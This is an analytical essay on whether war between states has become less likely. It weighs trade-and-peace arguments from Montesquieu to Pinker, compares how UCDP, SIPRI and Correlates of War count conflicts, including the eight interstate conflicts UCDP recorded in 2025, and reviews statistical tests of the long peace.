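# Has War Between States Become Less Likely? Connectivity, the Cost of Force and the Evidence

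## The claim and the terms it depends on

The idea that war between states is becoming less likely has a long history. Its defenders argue that governments resort to force less because trade and other links give countries more to lose by fighting, and because force has become costlier to use in other ways. For about three decades after the Cold War, the evidence seemed to favour them. RAND (2017), an American research organization, described a "growing consensus" that the traditional causes of war between states mattered less than before, partly because governments saw less to gain from seizing territory.

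Events since then have reopened the question. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP 2026) counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in any year since its records began in 1946. A war with Iran followed in February 2026. Siri Aas Rustad (2026) notes in *Conflict trends*, a survey for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, that several dormant border disputes had turned violent. News reports such as Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) cited the figure alongside the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker's argument that humanity is growing less violent, the best-known modern statement of the optimistic view.

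Yet the old argument also gained new support. *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports an estimate that doubling the trade between two countries cuts the probability of militarized conflict between them by roughly 30 percent. The economist Christopher Meissner co-wrote both the commentary and the study behind the estimate. The record count does not contradict the estimate, because trade may lower the risk for each pair of countries that trades more while the world total rises for other reasons. The argument therefore has to be broken into parts before anyone can test it.

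### The argument in five premises

1. States have become more connected.
2. Connection raises the cost of war, because fighting interrupts exchanges from which both sides profit.
3. Other costs of force have risen too, such as the damage that modern weapons do or the resistance that an occupying army meets.
4. When war costs more, governments choose it less often.
5. Nothing offsets this: no other change has made war cheaper, more tempting or harder to avoid to the same degree.

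Therefore interstate war has become less likely.

Trade and the other costs of force could each make war less likely independently. If trade restrained nobody, the argument could still rest on weapons, debt or hostile populations. Premise 4 has no such substitute, because a government that ignores costs, or passes them on to people who have no say, will not fight less when those costs rise.

Premise 5 matters more than its wording suggests, because the things that raise the cost of war may also create reasons to fight. According to The Irish Times' *Connectivity is the new battlefield*, the writer Mark Leonard argues in his book *The Age of Unpeace* that connection itself drives people apart by giving them the opportunity for conflict, reasons for it and weapons to wage it with. The CSIS commentators accept part of this. They cite the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a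 state can coerce a trading partner that needs the trade more than it does, and they call the point about exploitable dependence plainly correct. But they argue that trade still lowers the risk of conflict on average.

### Four claims about decline

The conclusion is that war is less likely than it used to be. People who say that war is in decline may mean this or one of several other things.

People who say that war has become less likely may mean that there are fewer wars. They may mean that wars have become less deadly, measured either by the number of deaths or by deaths relative to world population. Pinker defends the second measure in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*, a companion to his 2011 book. He argues that a larger population contains more potential killers and more potential victims, so a constant death toll in a growing world is an improvement.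 Others mean only the long peace, the period since 1945 in which the great powers have not fought a major war directly against each other. Still others mean that the risk is low today, which is a judgement about the years ahead and does not automatically follow from the past record. Pinker grants, when he discusses nuclear weapons, that an event with very low odds in any one year becomes probable over enough years.

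One of these claims can be true while another is false. In 2025, the great powers were still at peace with each other, but conflicts between states were not becoming fewer. OPB's *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (2026) lists eight interstate conflicts that year, from Russia's war in Ukraine to the border fighting between Thailand and Cambodia, none of which set one great power directly against another.

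### What counts as a war

An interstate war is sustained combat between the organized armed forces of two or more states that causes at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. This definition comes from the Correlates of War Project, which the political scientist J. David Singer and the historian Melvin Small founded to catalogue wars since 1816. Meredith Reid Sarkees sets out the project's rules in *The COW Typology of War*. Only the deaths of armed personnel count, including those who die later of wounds or of disease caught in the war zone.

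The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths is a convention. In *War Has Almost Ceased to Exist* (2009), the political scientist John Mueller recalls Singer telling him that the figure had more or less emerged from the analysis and had seemed rather low to the two founders. The Falklands War of 1982 between Britain and Argentina, with about 1,000 battle deaths, falls almost exactly on the threshold.

Interstate conflict is a wider category than war. UCDP records one when two or more governments fight over territory or over who governs, and at least 25 people die in battle in a calendar year. It reserves the word "war" for conflicts that reach 1,000 such deaths in a year. Unlike the Correlates of War Project, it counts civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment.

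These differences can decide whether a conflict counts as a war. If two states fight from November to February and lose a combined 700 soldiers before the new year and 700 after it, the Correlates of War Project counts a war, while UCDP records a minor conflict in each of two years. If an air campaign kills 600 soldiers and 500 civilians in one summer, UCDP records a war and the Correlates of War Project does not. UCDP also treats whoever controls a country's capital as its government, even if other states recognize a different one. That rule explains why the 2025 list includes the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthi movement, which holds the capital, Sanaa.

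A militarized dispute is a threat, display or use of force by one state against another, with or without deaths. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers 1816 to 2014 and counts only threats or actions aimed explicitly at another state's government, officials, forces, property or territory. Disputes are much more common than wars. The project lists about 300 disputes for the nine years from 1993 to 2001, while Mueller (2021), in *War is on the Rocks*, found only four interstate wars in the thirty years before he wrote: Ethiopia against Eritrea, Azerbaijan against Armenia, and the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. An estimate about militarized conflict, such as the 30 percent figure for trade, therefore may not apply to wars.

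### Connection, dependence and the threshold for violence

Connectivity means the flows that link states, such as trade, investment, finance, supply chains, data and travel, whether or not losing them would hurt. Interdependence means connections whose loss would hurt both sides. Two countries may sell each other large quantities of goods and still be barely interdependent, if each could buy those goods elsewhere within a month. A small flow can matter a great deal if it consists of a mineral or component that nobody else supplies.

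Premise 1 is about connectivity, which statisticians can measure fairly easily. Premise 2 requires interdependence, which is harder to measure because it depends on what each side could do if the flow between them stopped. Rising trade is therefore not, by itself, evidence that war has become costlier. Dependence is also not always mutual. The CSIS commentators cite Europe's reliance on Russian gas before February 2022 as a trade tie that left one side open to pressure.

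The threshold for violence is the point at which a government judges that using armed force is worth its cost and risk. A government with a higher threshold uses force less readily. Researchers cannot observe the threshold directly, so they infer it from what governments do. They have to allow for the possibility that a government held back because it had no quarrel worth fighting over, rather than because its threshold was high.

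The word "threshold" has two other uses. In international law, Article 51 of the United Nations Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself if an armed attack occurs, and lawyers dispute how grave a use of force must be to qualify. In datasets, the 25 or 1,000 deaths at which a conflict or a war is registered are only a counting rule. If a government fires one missile at an empty runway across the border and nobody dies, it has crossed its own threshold for violence, and lawyers may argue about whether its neighbour has suffered an armed attack, but UCDP will not record a conflict.

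### Where the argument comes from

The idea that trade promotes peace goes back at least to Book 20 of Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). "The natural effect of commerce is to incline to peace," he wrote, because two nations that trade become "reciprocally dependent", one having an interest in buying and the other in selling. This is the earliest well-known statement of premise 2. He also credited commerce with softening barbarous manners and making those of his own day less ferocious. But he added that commerce does not unite individuals as it unites nations, and that where the commercial spirit rules alone, people put a price on every human action.

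Immanuel Kant gave a different reason in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that citizens will hesitate where war requires their consent, since they will have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. A ruler who owns the state gives up none of his banquets or hunts and can decide on war as if it were a party. In Kant's version of premise 4, a heavier burden therefore restrains a government only if those who decide on war are among those who bear it.

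Later in his essay, in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, Kant wrote that the spirit of commerce is incompatible with war and sooner or later takes hold in every state, so that governments promote peace out of self-interest, "without any moral urge". He thought this tendency was too uncertain to predict the future but strong enough to make working for peace a duty.

Kant also saw forces that make war more likely. He thought state credit, the invention of a commercial people, was dangerous because it gave governments a war chest larger than any treasury. He also worried that standing armies could make peace so expensive that a ruler would start a short war to be rid of the burden. Both remarks are early objections to premise 5, and the second is a reminder to compare the cost of war with the cost of staying at peace.

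Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1909) argued that conquering an industrial country does not enrich the conqueror, because the country's wealth rests on credit and contracts. A conqueror who confiscates property destroys the credit that gave it value and, because finance crosses borders, damages his own economy. If he leaves property alone, the wealth stays with the inhabitants. Angell observed that no individual German acquired any Alsatian property when Germany annexed Alsace. He added that investors did not seem to think armies made countries rich, since Belgian three percent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82.

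Angell's preface of October 1913 states his thesis as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile", and makes the solution of the problem of war depend on people realizing this. The war that began ten months later did not contradict that thesis, although readers often remember him as having declared war impossible. The war does count against any version of premise 4 in which costs alone restrain governments, because a government acts on the cost it expects, and its estimate may be badly wrong.

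Mueller (1989), in *Retreat from Doomsday*, accepted much of the conclusion but rejected the usual argument for it. He argued that major war, meaning war among developed countries, was disappearing as duelling and slavery had. Those institutions still worked, but died out because people came to find them undesirable. He held that growing destructiveness could not explain the change, since earlier wars of annihilation had produced no lasting revulsion, and he thought nuclear weapons had made little difference to events. On his account, France and Germany no longer even think of war with each other as an option. If he is right, governments in the most peaceful relationships in the world are not comparing the costs of war with a threshold.

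In his 2021 essay, Mueller also argued that peace leads to trade, rather than the other way around. In his view, France and Germany built their coal and steel community, the forerunner of the European Union, because they already wanted peace, and trade flourishes where people expect peace to last. He partly agrees with Angell, however, since one of the ideas whose spread he credited in 1989 is the belief that war is a poor way to get rich.

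Pinker (2012) summarizes the statistics on war among great powers and developed countries as four overlapping patterns: no cycles, a large amount of randomness, a long decline in how often wars occur and how long they last, and a long rise in their destructiveness that turned sharply downward after 1945. The randomness, he wrote, "should keep us humble and cautious". Because chance plays so large a part, neither a few bad years such as 2024 and 2025 nor a few good decades can settle whether war has become less likely.

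## The record of wars between states

Testing whether war has declined requires a long record. The longest is the Correlates of War Project's list, which covers the years since 1816. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 interstate wars from that list, dating from 1823 to 2003. UCDP and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) jointly keep a shorter record, from 1946 to 2025, which includes much smaller conflicts.

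### What each dataset leaves out

Clauset and colleagues accept that the Correlates of War figures understate the harm of war by leaving out civilian deaths, but note that military deaths tend to be counted more reliably. The list of interstate wars also omits colonial conquests, because one side was not a recognized state. Our World in Data's (2023) comparison of conflict datasets shows that Correlates of War lists these "extrastate" wars separately. The nineteenth century therefore looks calmer in the interstate series than it was for much of Africa and Asia. The latest war on the list began in 2003, so a trend line drawn from it excludes the invasion of Ukraine and any later wars.

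UCDP has stricter rules for what counts as a conflict. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) requires that the two sides have stated what they are fighting over and that all 25 deaths occur between one pair of opponents. It separates primary parties, which have the quarrel, from secondary parties, which send troops to help and do not create a new conflict by doing so. UCDP treats the United States as a secondary party on Israel's side against Iran, so the American bombing of Iran in June 2025 did not add a conflict to that year's total.

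Under the same rule, a conflict still counts as a civil war when foreign armies join it, so the count of wars between states leaves out much of the force that states use abroad. In UCDP's provisional data for the first half of 2026, which Our World in Data republishes, foreign troops took part in 17 of the 36 internal conflicts.

Pettersson also warns that the data are more likely to miss conflicts from the early decades and in poorer countries, because the compilers leave out cases on which they lack good information. Some of the rise in recorded conflicts since 1946 may therefore be due to more complete reporting. The bias is probably weaker for fighting between governments, which attracts more notice than a rural insurgency.

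The militarized dispute data avoid the problem of death thresholds, but they end in 2014, so they cannot show whether threats and shows of force also increased during the latest rise in deadly conflict.

### Fewer giant wars, but not fewer wars

The Correlates of War list does not show wars becoming less frequent after 1945. It includes 57 interstate wars from 1823 to 1945, or about one every 26 months, and 38 from 1946 to 2003, or about one every 18 months.

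The change is in the largest wars. The 38 wars since 1946 killed about 3.5 million combatants, an average of 93,334 each. The Second World War, counted the same way, killed 16.6 million, nearly five times as many. Clauset and colleagues argue that counting wars without regard to size is misleading, because one war that kills 500,000 people is worse than ten that kill 5,000 each.

The average is a poor guide to the typical war, though. Half of the interstate wars since 1823 killed 7,900 combatants or fewer. A few very large wars account for most of the deaths, so the trend in deaths depends mainly on whether another such war has happened yet. Whether their absence since 1945 could be luck is a separate statistical question.

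After the Cold War, wars between states became rare. Mueller's count of four in thirty years is somewhat low, because the Correlates of War list also includes NATO's air war over Kosovo and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, both in 1999. Even so, the UCDP paper *Organized violence 1989–2022, and the return of conflict between states* calls Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 the first large-scale interstate war in twenty years. It also describes the invasion as the first interstate conflict since the Second World War in which a major power sought both to annex territory and to subjugate another state.

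New borders complicate these comparisons because they can turn a civil war into an interstate one. Eritrean rebels fought the Ethiopian government from 1961, and UCDP codes that as an internal conflict. Eritrea became independent in 1993, so when the same two sides fought again in 1998, it was a war between states. Other interstate wars since the Cold War also grew out of the breakup of a country. Armenia and Azerbaijan were both part of the Soviet Union until 1991, as were Russia and Ukraine.

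### From two conflicts to eight

UCDP recorded two interstate conflicts in 2023, four in 2024 and eight in 2025. The two in 2023 were Russia's war in Ukraine and the conflict between Iran and Israel, which UCDP dates from 2018, when Israel began to strike Iranian positions in Syria. The 2025 list also included the conflicts between India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, Israel and Syria, and Israel and Yemen, as well as the American and British campaign against the Houthis.

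These eight were among the 65 conflicts Uppsala University counted with a state on at least one side, the most since 1946. The other 57 were between a government and an armed group. Thirteen of the 65 reached 1,000 battle deaths, the most since 1992.

UCDP attributes at least 94,700 battle deaths in 2025 to the fighting between Russia and Ukraine, 62 percent of the worldwide total. OPB reports that 77,700 of these were on the Russian side and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side. The war killed about as many people in that one year as the average interstate war since 1946 killed in total.

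Most of the other seven were far smaller. In its announcement, Uppsala University uses the word "war" for only two of the eight, Russia against Ukraine and Iran against Israel. So 2025 set a record for interstate conflicts, but not necessarily for interstate wars.

### Why another institute counts six

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also counted a rise, but from three armed conflicts between states in 2024 to six in 2025. Its survey of 2024, *Armed conflict and conflict management* (Davis and Pfeifer Cruz, 2025), listed India and Pakistan, Iran and Israel, and Russia and Ukraine. SIPRI (2026) listed the same three for 2025 and added Afghanistan and Pakistan, Cambodia and Thailand, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda.

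The threshold does not explain the gap, because SIPRI also normally requires 25 deaths. The two institutes agree on five conflicts and disagree on four.

| Conflict in 2025 | UCDP | SIPRI |
|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | yes | yes |
| Iran–Israel | yes | yes |
| India–Pakistan | yes | yes |
| Afghanistan–Pakistan | yes | yes |
| Cambodia–Thailand | yes | yes |
| Israel–Syria | yes | no |
| Israel–Yemen | yes | no |
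| United States and Britain–Yemen | yes | no |
| Congo–Rwanda | no | yes |

Two of the differences arise because the Houthis count as Yemen's government under UCDP's rule about capitals. *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption* (Haggag 2026), SIPRI's introduction to the same yearbook, groups the Houthis with Hamas and Hezbollah as non-state actors, so fighting them is not formally interstate war. The difference over Congo and Rwanda also comes from UCDP's rules. Rwanda has backed rebels inside Congo, and UCDP still classes a conflict as internal when a foreign army joins the rebels.

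Neither list is wrong. They answer slightly different questions, and on both the number doubled between 2024 and 2025.

Deaths are harder to establish. SIPRI takes its figures from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which logs individual violent events. ACLED recorded about 80,200 deaths in Ukraine and Russia in 2025, some 14,500 fewer than UCDP. The two sources also disagree on whether total deaths across all conflicts rose or fell between 2024 and 2025. ACLED's total fell by 4.2 percent, to 238,000, while UCDP's rose from 187,000 to about 244,600.

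### First counts and the figures for 2026

UCDP also revises its own numbers. Its researchers first put deaths from organized violence in 2022 at 237,000, but a year later Davies, Engström and colleagues, in *Organized Violence 1989–2023, and the Prevalence of Organized Crime Groups*, raised the figure to 310,000. UCDP appears to have lowered it since, because DW's *'Conflict Trends': Civil wars, international fights hit high* (2026) names only 1994 and 2021, not 2022, as deadlier than 2025. The war of 2020 to 2022 in Ethiopia's Tigray region probably accounts for much of these changes, since its dead are hard to count and to assign to a year.

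The errors are probably mostly undercounts. UCDP tells its coders to be moderate and to disregard figures they cannot trust, and it publishes low and high estimates beside the best one. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (2026), which surveyed those coders, describes the bias in such data as likely but of unknown extent. Undercounting matters a great deal for small interstate conflicts, because a few more verified deaths can put a border clash on the list.

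In its provisional data for 2026, UCDP had registered 39 conflicts involving states by the end of June. Of these, 36 were internal. The other three appear to be Russia's war in Ukraine, fighting that involves Pakistan, and the Iran war.

Comparing three conflicts with eight understates 2025, because some conflicts will reach 25 deaths only later in the year and, as Our World in Data cautions, the quarterly reports often underestimate deaths. The count also doesn't measure the scale of interstate fighting, which had already killed at least 1,821 civilians by June. The data so far don't show whether the rise has continued or ended.

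### Counting per pair of states

The world has many more states than it had in 1946, so many more pairs of states could go to war. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The United Nations had 55 members at the end of 1946, which makes 1,485 pairs, and now has 193, which makes 18,528. Membership has grown about three and a half times, and the number of pairs more than twelve times.

Measured per pair of states, the record year of 2025 looks much less alarming. Its eight conflicts among 18,528 pairs come to 4.3 per 10,000, while a single conflict among the 1,485 pairs of 1946 would have come to 6.7.

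But UN membership undercounts the states of 1946, when Italy, Japan, Portugal and Switzerland, among others, were not members. Using the list of states in UCDP's codebook changes the answer. That list, which leaves out countries with fewer than 250,000 people, has 71 states for 1946 and 174 today.

| Census of states | Pairs in 1946 | Pairs now | Rate if 1946 had one conflict | Rate in 2025, with eight |
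|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN members | 1,485 | 18,528 | 6.7 per 10,000 | 4.3 per 10,000 |
| UCDP's list | 2,485 | 15,051 | 4.0 per 10,000 | 5.3 per 10,000 |

A more basic problem is that most pairs of states could never fight. Bolivia and Bhutan are landlocked countries on opposite sides of the world, with no quarrel and no means of reaching each other. When Fiji became independent in 1970, it formed a new pair with every other state, but war with nearly all of them was no more likely than before. Dividing by the number of pairs therefore makes the world look more peaceful each time a small country appears, even if no state has changed its behaviour.

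Our World in Data's figures per pair allow a rough correction. They cover 197 countries, which form 19,306 pairs, but only about 4,250 of those pairs, or 22 percent, are within one region. Seven of the eight conflicts in 2025 were within a region, and the exception was the American and British campaign in the Red Sea. The Middle East has 15 countries, which form 105 pairs, and three of those pairs were in conflict, a rate nearly 70 times that of the world as a whole. Many researchers go further and study only "politically relevant" pairs, in which the two states share a border or at least one is a major power. This definition leaves out Iran and Israel, which do not border each other but fight with missiles and aircraft.

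Another measure is how likely a state is to be in a conflict with any other state, which is closer to what a citizen would want to know. The six conflicts between states that SIPRI counted in 2025 involved at least 13 states, about 7 percent of the UN's members, up from seven states the year before.

UCDP's count rose fourfold between 2023 and 2025. The number of states hardly changed, so the rise is about fourfold whichever denominator is used. The choice of denominator matters for comparisons across decades, where a rate per pair of states supports the idea of decline far more strongly than a plain count does.

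### Counting per head

World population has grown from about 2.5 billion in 1950 to about 8.2 billion. In 2025 the Russia–Ukraine war killed roughly 1.2 of every 100,000 people in the world. The same number of deaths in 1950 would have been 3.8 per 100,000. Battle deaths in the Second World War ran at something like 120 per 100,000 a year, about a hundred times the 2025 rate for the Russia–Ukraine war.

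Pinker prefers this measure, but under it, births in countries far from any front make a war look milder. Among the roughly 180 million people of Russia and Ukraine, the rate was about 53 per 100,000. Neither rate quite measures how readily governments choose war, since a government that invades its neighbour has made the same decision whether the world holds two billion people or eight. Deaths per head are better evidence of how dangerous war is to live with than of how often states start one.

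### Wounds that no longer kill

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal argued in *Dead Wrong?* (2014) that a fall in battle deaths may reflect better medical care and protection rather than less fighting, a problem for every series that uses a death threshold. Soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them, she argued, thanks to preventive medicine, better surgery near the front, faster evacuation and body armour. She found that the ratio of wounded to killed had risen from roughly three to one in earlier wars to about ten to one for American forces in recent ones.

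The ratio of wounded to dead can determine whether a small war is recorded. Suppose two armies suffer 4,000 casualties between them. At three wounded for each death, 1,000 soldiers die and the Correlates of War Project records a war. At ten to one, about 360 die and the project records no war, although the number of casualties is the same. The project also counts deaths from disease, so vaccines and clean water lower its figures too.

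Medicine is too small a factor to explain the whole change. If every interstate war since 1946 had had ten wounded for each death, restoring the old ratio of three to one with the same total casualties would multiply deaths by 2.75. The total for the 38 wars would rise from about 3.5 million to 9.8 million, still well below the 16.6 million of the Second World War. This adjustment is too large, because few armies have had American standards of care and the improvement came gradually. Better medicine also cannot explain the long peace among the great powers.

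Fazal herself concluded that scholars had exaggerated the decline, and she is persuasive on that point. Her objection is weakest against the dispute data and UCDP's low threshold, which the 360 deaths in the example would easily pass. It also applies to the present, because if the wounded survive more often now than in the 1950s, UCDP's count for 2025 understates the amount of fighting, and the recent rise is steeper than the figures show.

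## Whether the long peace could be chance

The great powers have gone about 80 years without a major war against each other, but that could be luck. Wars start at irregular intervals and very large ones are rare, so long periods without one can occur even when the underlying risk stays the same. Judging whether the risk has fallen therefore requires estimating how likely such a long peace would be if it had not.

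### Wars that start at random

In the mid-twentieth century, Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker pacifist, supplied the standard model of an unchanging risk of war. He collected data on what he called deadly quarrels and argued that wars start at random but at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. In this model, the chance of a war starting next year is the same whether the last one began a month ago or fifty years ago.

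If wars start at an average rate of λ per year, the probability that exactly *k* of them start in *T* years is

P(*k*) = (λ*T*)^*k* × e^(−λ*T*) / *k*!

and the probability that none starts is e^(−λ*T*).

If great-power wars start once every 25 years on average, we would expect 3.2 of them in 80 years, and the chance of none is e^(−3.2), about 4 percent. By convention, researchers treat a result with a probability below 5 percent as significant, so the long peace would narrowly count as evidence of change. If such wars start once every 40 years, the chance of none is e^(−2), about 14 percent, which is too high to count.

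| Average gap between great-power wars | Wars expected in 80 years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 19 years | 4.2 | 1% |
| 25 years | 3.2 | 4% |
| 40 years | 2.0 | 14% |
| 65 years | 1.2 | 29% |
| 100 years | 0.8 | 45% |

The historical record supports more than one rate of great-power war. Great powers fought each other directly about seven times between 1815 and 1945, from the Crimean War to the Second World War, or about once every 19 years. But most of those wars were far smaller than the catastrophe people have in mind when they talk about the long peace. Counting only the two world wars gives a rate of one every 65 years, and at that rate 80 years without one would not be unusual. The starting date is also open to argument. American and Chinese armies fought each other in Korea, and if that counts as a great-power war, the long peace began only in 1953.

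The percentages in the table also don't give the probability that nothing has changed, because that depends on the alternative. Suppose an observer in 1945 thought it equally likely that the rate would stay at one war every 25 years or drop to one every 100. Eighty years without a war are 11 times as probable at the lower rate, so the observer should now put the odds of a drop at 11 to 1. If the old rate was one war every 40 years, the odds are only about 3 to 1.

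### Why a few wars dominate the death toll

Richardson's other claim concerned size. He argued that the number of deaths in a war follows a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but nowhere near as rare as under a bell curve. The probability that a war kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−α), for all wars above some minimum size. The exponent α sets how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. The share of those wars that reach at least size *x* is

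P(*X* ≥ *x*) = (*x* / *x*min)^(−(α − 1))

Aaron Clauset tested both claims on the 95 interstate wars of the Correlates of War list in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He could not distinguish the start dates from a Poisson process. The sizes of the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fitted a power law with an exponent of about 1.53. Among those wars, the number above a given size falls by about 70 percent each time that size is multiplied by ten.

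Clauset illustrates how strange a power law is by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see long runs of tiny people and could easily conclude, wrongly, that Americans were shrinking.

The two formulas together give a rough estimate of the risk of another war on the scale of the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million combatants. About 1.6 percent of wars above the minimum size should be that large. A new interstate war began every 1.91 years on average, and just over half exceeded the minimum, so the expected number of wars on that scale is about 0.46 per century. The chance of at least one in a century is about 37 percent. Clauset's fuller calculation, which refits the model to many resampled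 versions of the record, gives 43 percent. Both estimates assume that the risk has not changed since 1823.

### Tests that find no clear change

Clauset also tested whether the long peace could be chance by keeping the start years of the 95 wars and repeatedly giving each war a size drawn at random from the sizes of the real wars. He called a war large if it killed at least 26,625 combatants, which puts it in the top quarter. The real record has 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and only 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Yet 62 percent of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as 1940 to 2003.

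That figure is the chance that such a stretch turns up anywhere in 181 years. The chance for 1940 to 2003 alone is much lower. At the earlier rate, those 64 years should have had about ten large wars, and the Poisson probability of five or fewer is between 5 and 6 percent. Clauset's question about the whole record is fairer if people picked out the period only because it looked quiet. Defenders of the long peace can reply that 1945 is not an arbitrary date, since nuclear weapons and the United Nations both arrived that year.

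Clauset then extended the simulations and found that the postwar pattern would have to last about 100 more years to become statistically significant. Even if no large war had started anywhere after 2003, it would have become significant only a few decades sooner, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since ruled out that scenario.

Failing to detect a change is weak evidence that none occurred. The standard error of an exponent α estimated from *n* wars is roughly (α − 1)/√*n*. Fewer than 20 interstate wars since 1945 are above Clauset's minimum size, so an exponent estimated from them has a standard error of about 0.13. A shift from 1.53 to 1.7 would be hard to detect in so few wars, yet it would make wars as large as the Second World War nearly four times rarer. Clauset accepts that the process may have changed but argues that the change cannot have been dramatic. The sizes of wars alone,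 however, do not rule out a nearly fourfold drop in the risk of a war that large.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), the statistician Pasquale Cirillo and the risk scholar Nassim Nicholas Taleb assembled data on 565 conflicts from the year 1 to 2015, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The data include civil wars, civilian deaths and some mass killings by dictatorships. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came once every 93 years on average. At that rate, the chance of 60 years without one is e^(−60/93), or 52 percent, so the absence of such a conflict after the mid-1950s is not surprising. Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the data are not evidence for or against a change in the risk.

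They also argued that the average size of past conflicts understates the danger, because a short record usually misses the rarest and largest ones. To estimate the true average, they used the fact that no war can kill more people than are alive. For conflicts that killed the equivalent of at least 145,000 people in today's population, they estimated an average of about 37 million deaths, compared with 18 million in the record.

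Cirillo and Taleb's results barely changed when they randomly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts, which answers some of the worry about ancient death tolls. But Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel set the study aside in *After the Hemoclysm*, a defence of the decline thesis, because the dataset is not public and Cirillo and Taleb did not look for a break at any particular date. A rate averaged over two thousand years is also little evidence of whether modern governments have become more reluctant to fight.

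Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, separated how often states use force from how deadly the resulting wars are. He counted uses of force of any size, and in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline* he compared each one to a roll of the dice, since nobody knows beforehand how large the war will become. He then adjusted for opportunity by looking only at pairs of states that matter to each other. The Mershon Center's *Is War Really Disappearing* describes an early version of this work, in which the unadjusted number of uses of force held roughly steady through the First World War and then rose.

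Braumoeller's *Only the Dead* (2019) reports large swings in the rate at which conflicts begin. According to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), the median rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, leaving aside jumps during the world wars, and then fell by more than half. After that fall, the rate could still have been almost twice its 1815 level. The Mershon Center reports that Braumoeller also found any apparent drop in the deadliness of war to be within the normal range of variation. His research lab's summary, *Trends in International Warfare*, concludes that extremely lethal wars are no less likely today than in the 1930s.

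Pinker objected, in an exchange with National Geographic, that Braumoeller's count mixes trivial shots with wars that kill many people. The American cruise missiles fired at Sudan in 1998 carried far less risk of escalation than the invasion of Iraq in 2003. This is a fair objection to treating every use of force as equally likely to escalate, but it does not account for a fourfold rise. A review for PRIO found Braumoeller convincing on how often conflicts begin, but criticized him for attacking a claim Pinker had not made, that war has declined steadily for centuries.

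### Tests that find a break

Clauset's test asks whether one unchanging process could have produced the whole record. A change-point analysis instead searches for the dates at which the record divides best into different periods. The method tries many ways of cutting a series into segments and measures how badly a separate distribution fits each one. It then adds a penalty for every cut, because more cuts always improve the fit. The best division minimizes

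cost of segment 1 + cost of segment 2 + … + penalty for the number of cuts

Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied a version of this to the same 95 interstate wars. Their model covers the full range of war sizes, whereas Clauset's power law describes only the larger wars. They found that the distribution of battle deaths most likely shifted toward fewer deaths in 1950. An earlier version of their work, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, had put the change in 1965. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo research magazine, that the exact date is uncertain but the difference in deaths before and after the break is clear. The uncertainty matters for any explanation, because protests against the Vietnam War cannot have caused a change in 1950, and a change in 1965 would have come twenty years after the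 first use of nuclear weapons.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, made fewer assumptions about how war sizes are distributed and did not limit the number of breaks. They first tested the available methods on artificial data with a known break, and most missed it or detected false ones. They chose two penalties for adding breaks and fully trusted only the breaks found with both. In the Correlates of War data, including civil and colonial wars, they found two breaks, one just before the First World War and one just after the Second.

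Dividing deaths by world population produced additional candidate breaks in 1883 and 1994, with less agreement between the penalties. A second dataset, by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, gave similar results, with firmer support for the 1994 break in the population-adjusted figures. Wars between non-state groups showed no break, a reassuring sign that the method does not find change everywhere.

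Two breaks around the world wars are good evidence that the years from about 1910 to 1950 were exceptionally violent, but not that the years since 1950 have been exceptionally peaceful compared with the nineteenth century. Fagan and colleagues also looked only for sudden changes, so they could not test for the gradual decline that Mueller describes.

Jacobs and Chen (2026), in *Pi-Change*, reanalysed the same family of data with a method that lowers the penalty for placing breaks near dates chosen in advance. They chose 1914 and 1939, and the method placed breaks at 1913 and 1946 while dropping several others that the standard version had found. They read this as support for the long peace, but it adds little independent evidence because the wars are the same and the method favoured dates near the two world wars. It does show that 1946 fits the end of the violent period better than 1939,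 the date they had supplied.

van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check*, used a simpler approach on 570 wars between and within states from Gleditsch's list. He split the record at each possible year and asked how probable it was that large wars made up a smaller share afterwards. With raw deaths, the probability, averaged over war sizes, never rose above 37 percent. With deaths divided by world population, it passed 66 percent in 1940 and stayed above that level, and 1947 emerged as the most likely turning point.

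### A different list of wars

The tests on interstate wars omit colonial conquests because the Correlates of War list does. Spagat and colleagues attribute the gap to the list's rule for the years before the League of Nations, which counted a state as a party only if Britain or France recognized it. The list has no interstate wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a dataset by the political scientist Jason Lyall that covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. It defines these as wars between organized armies with at least 500 battlefield deaths, whether or not anyone recognized the belligerents as states.

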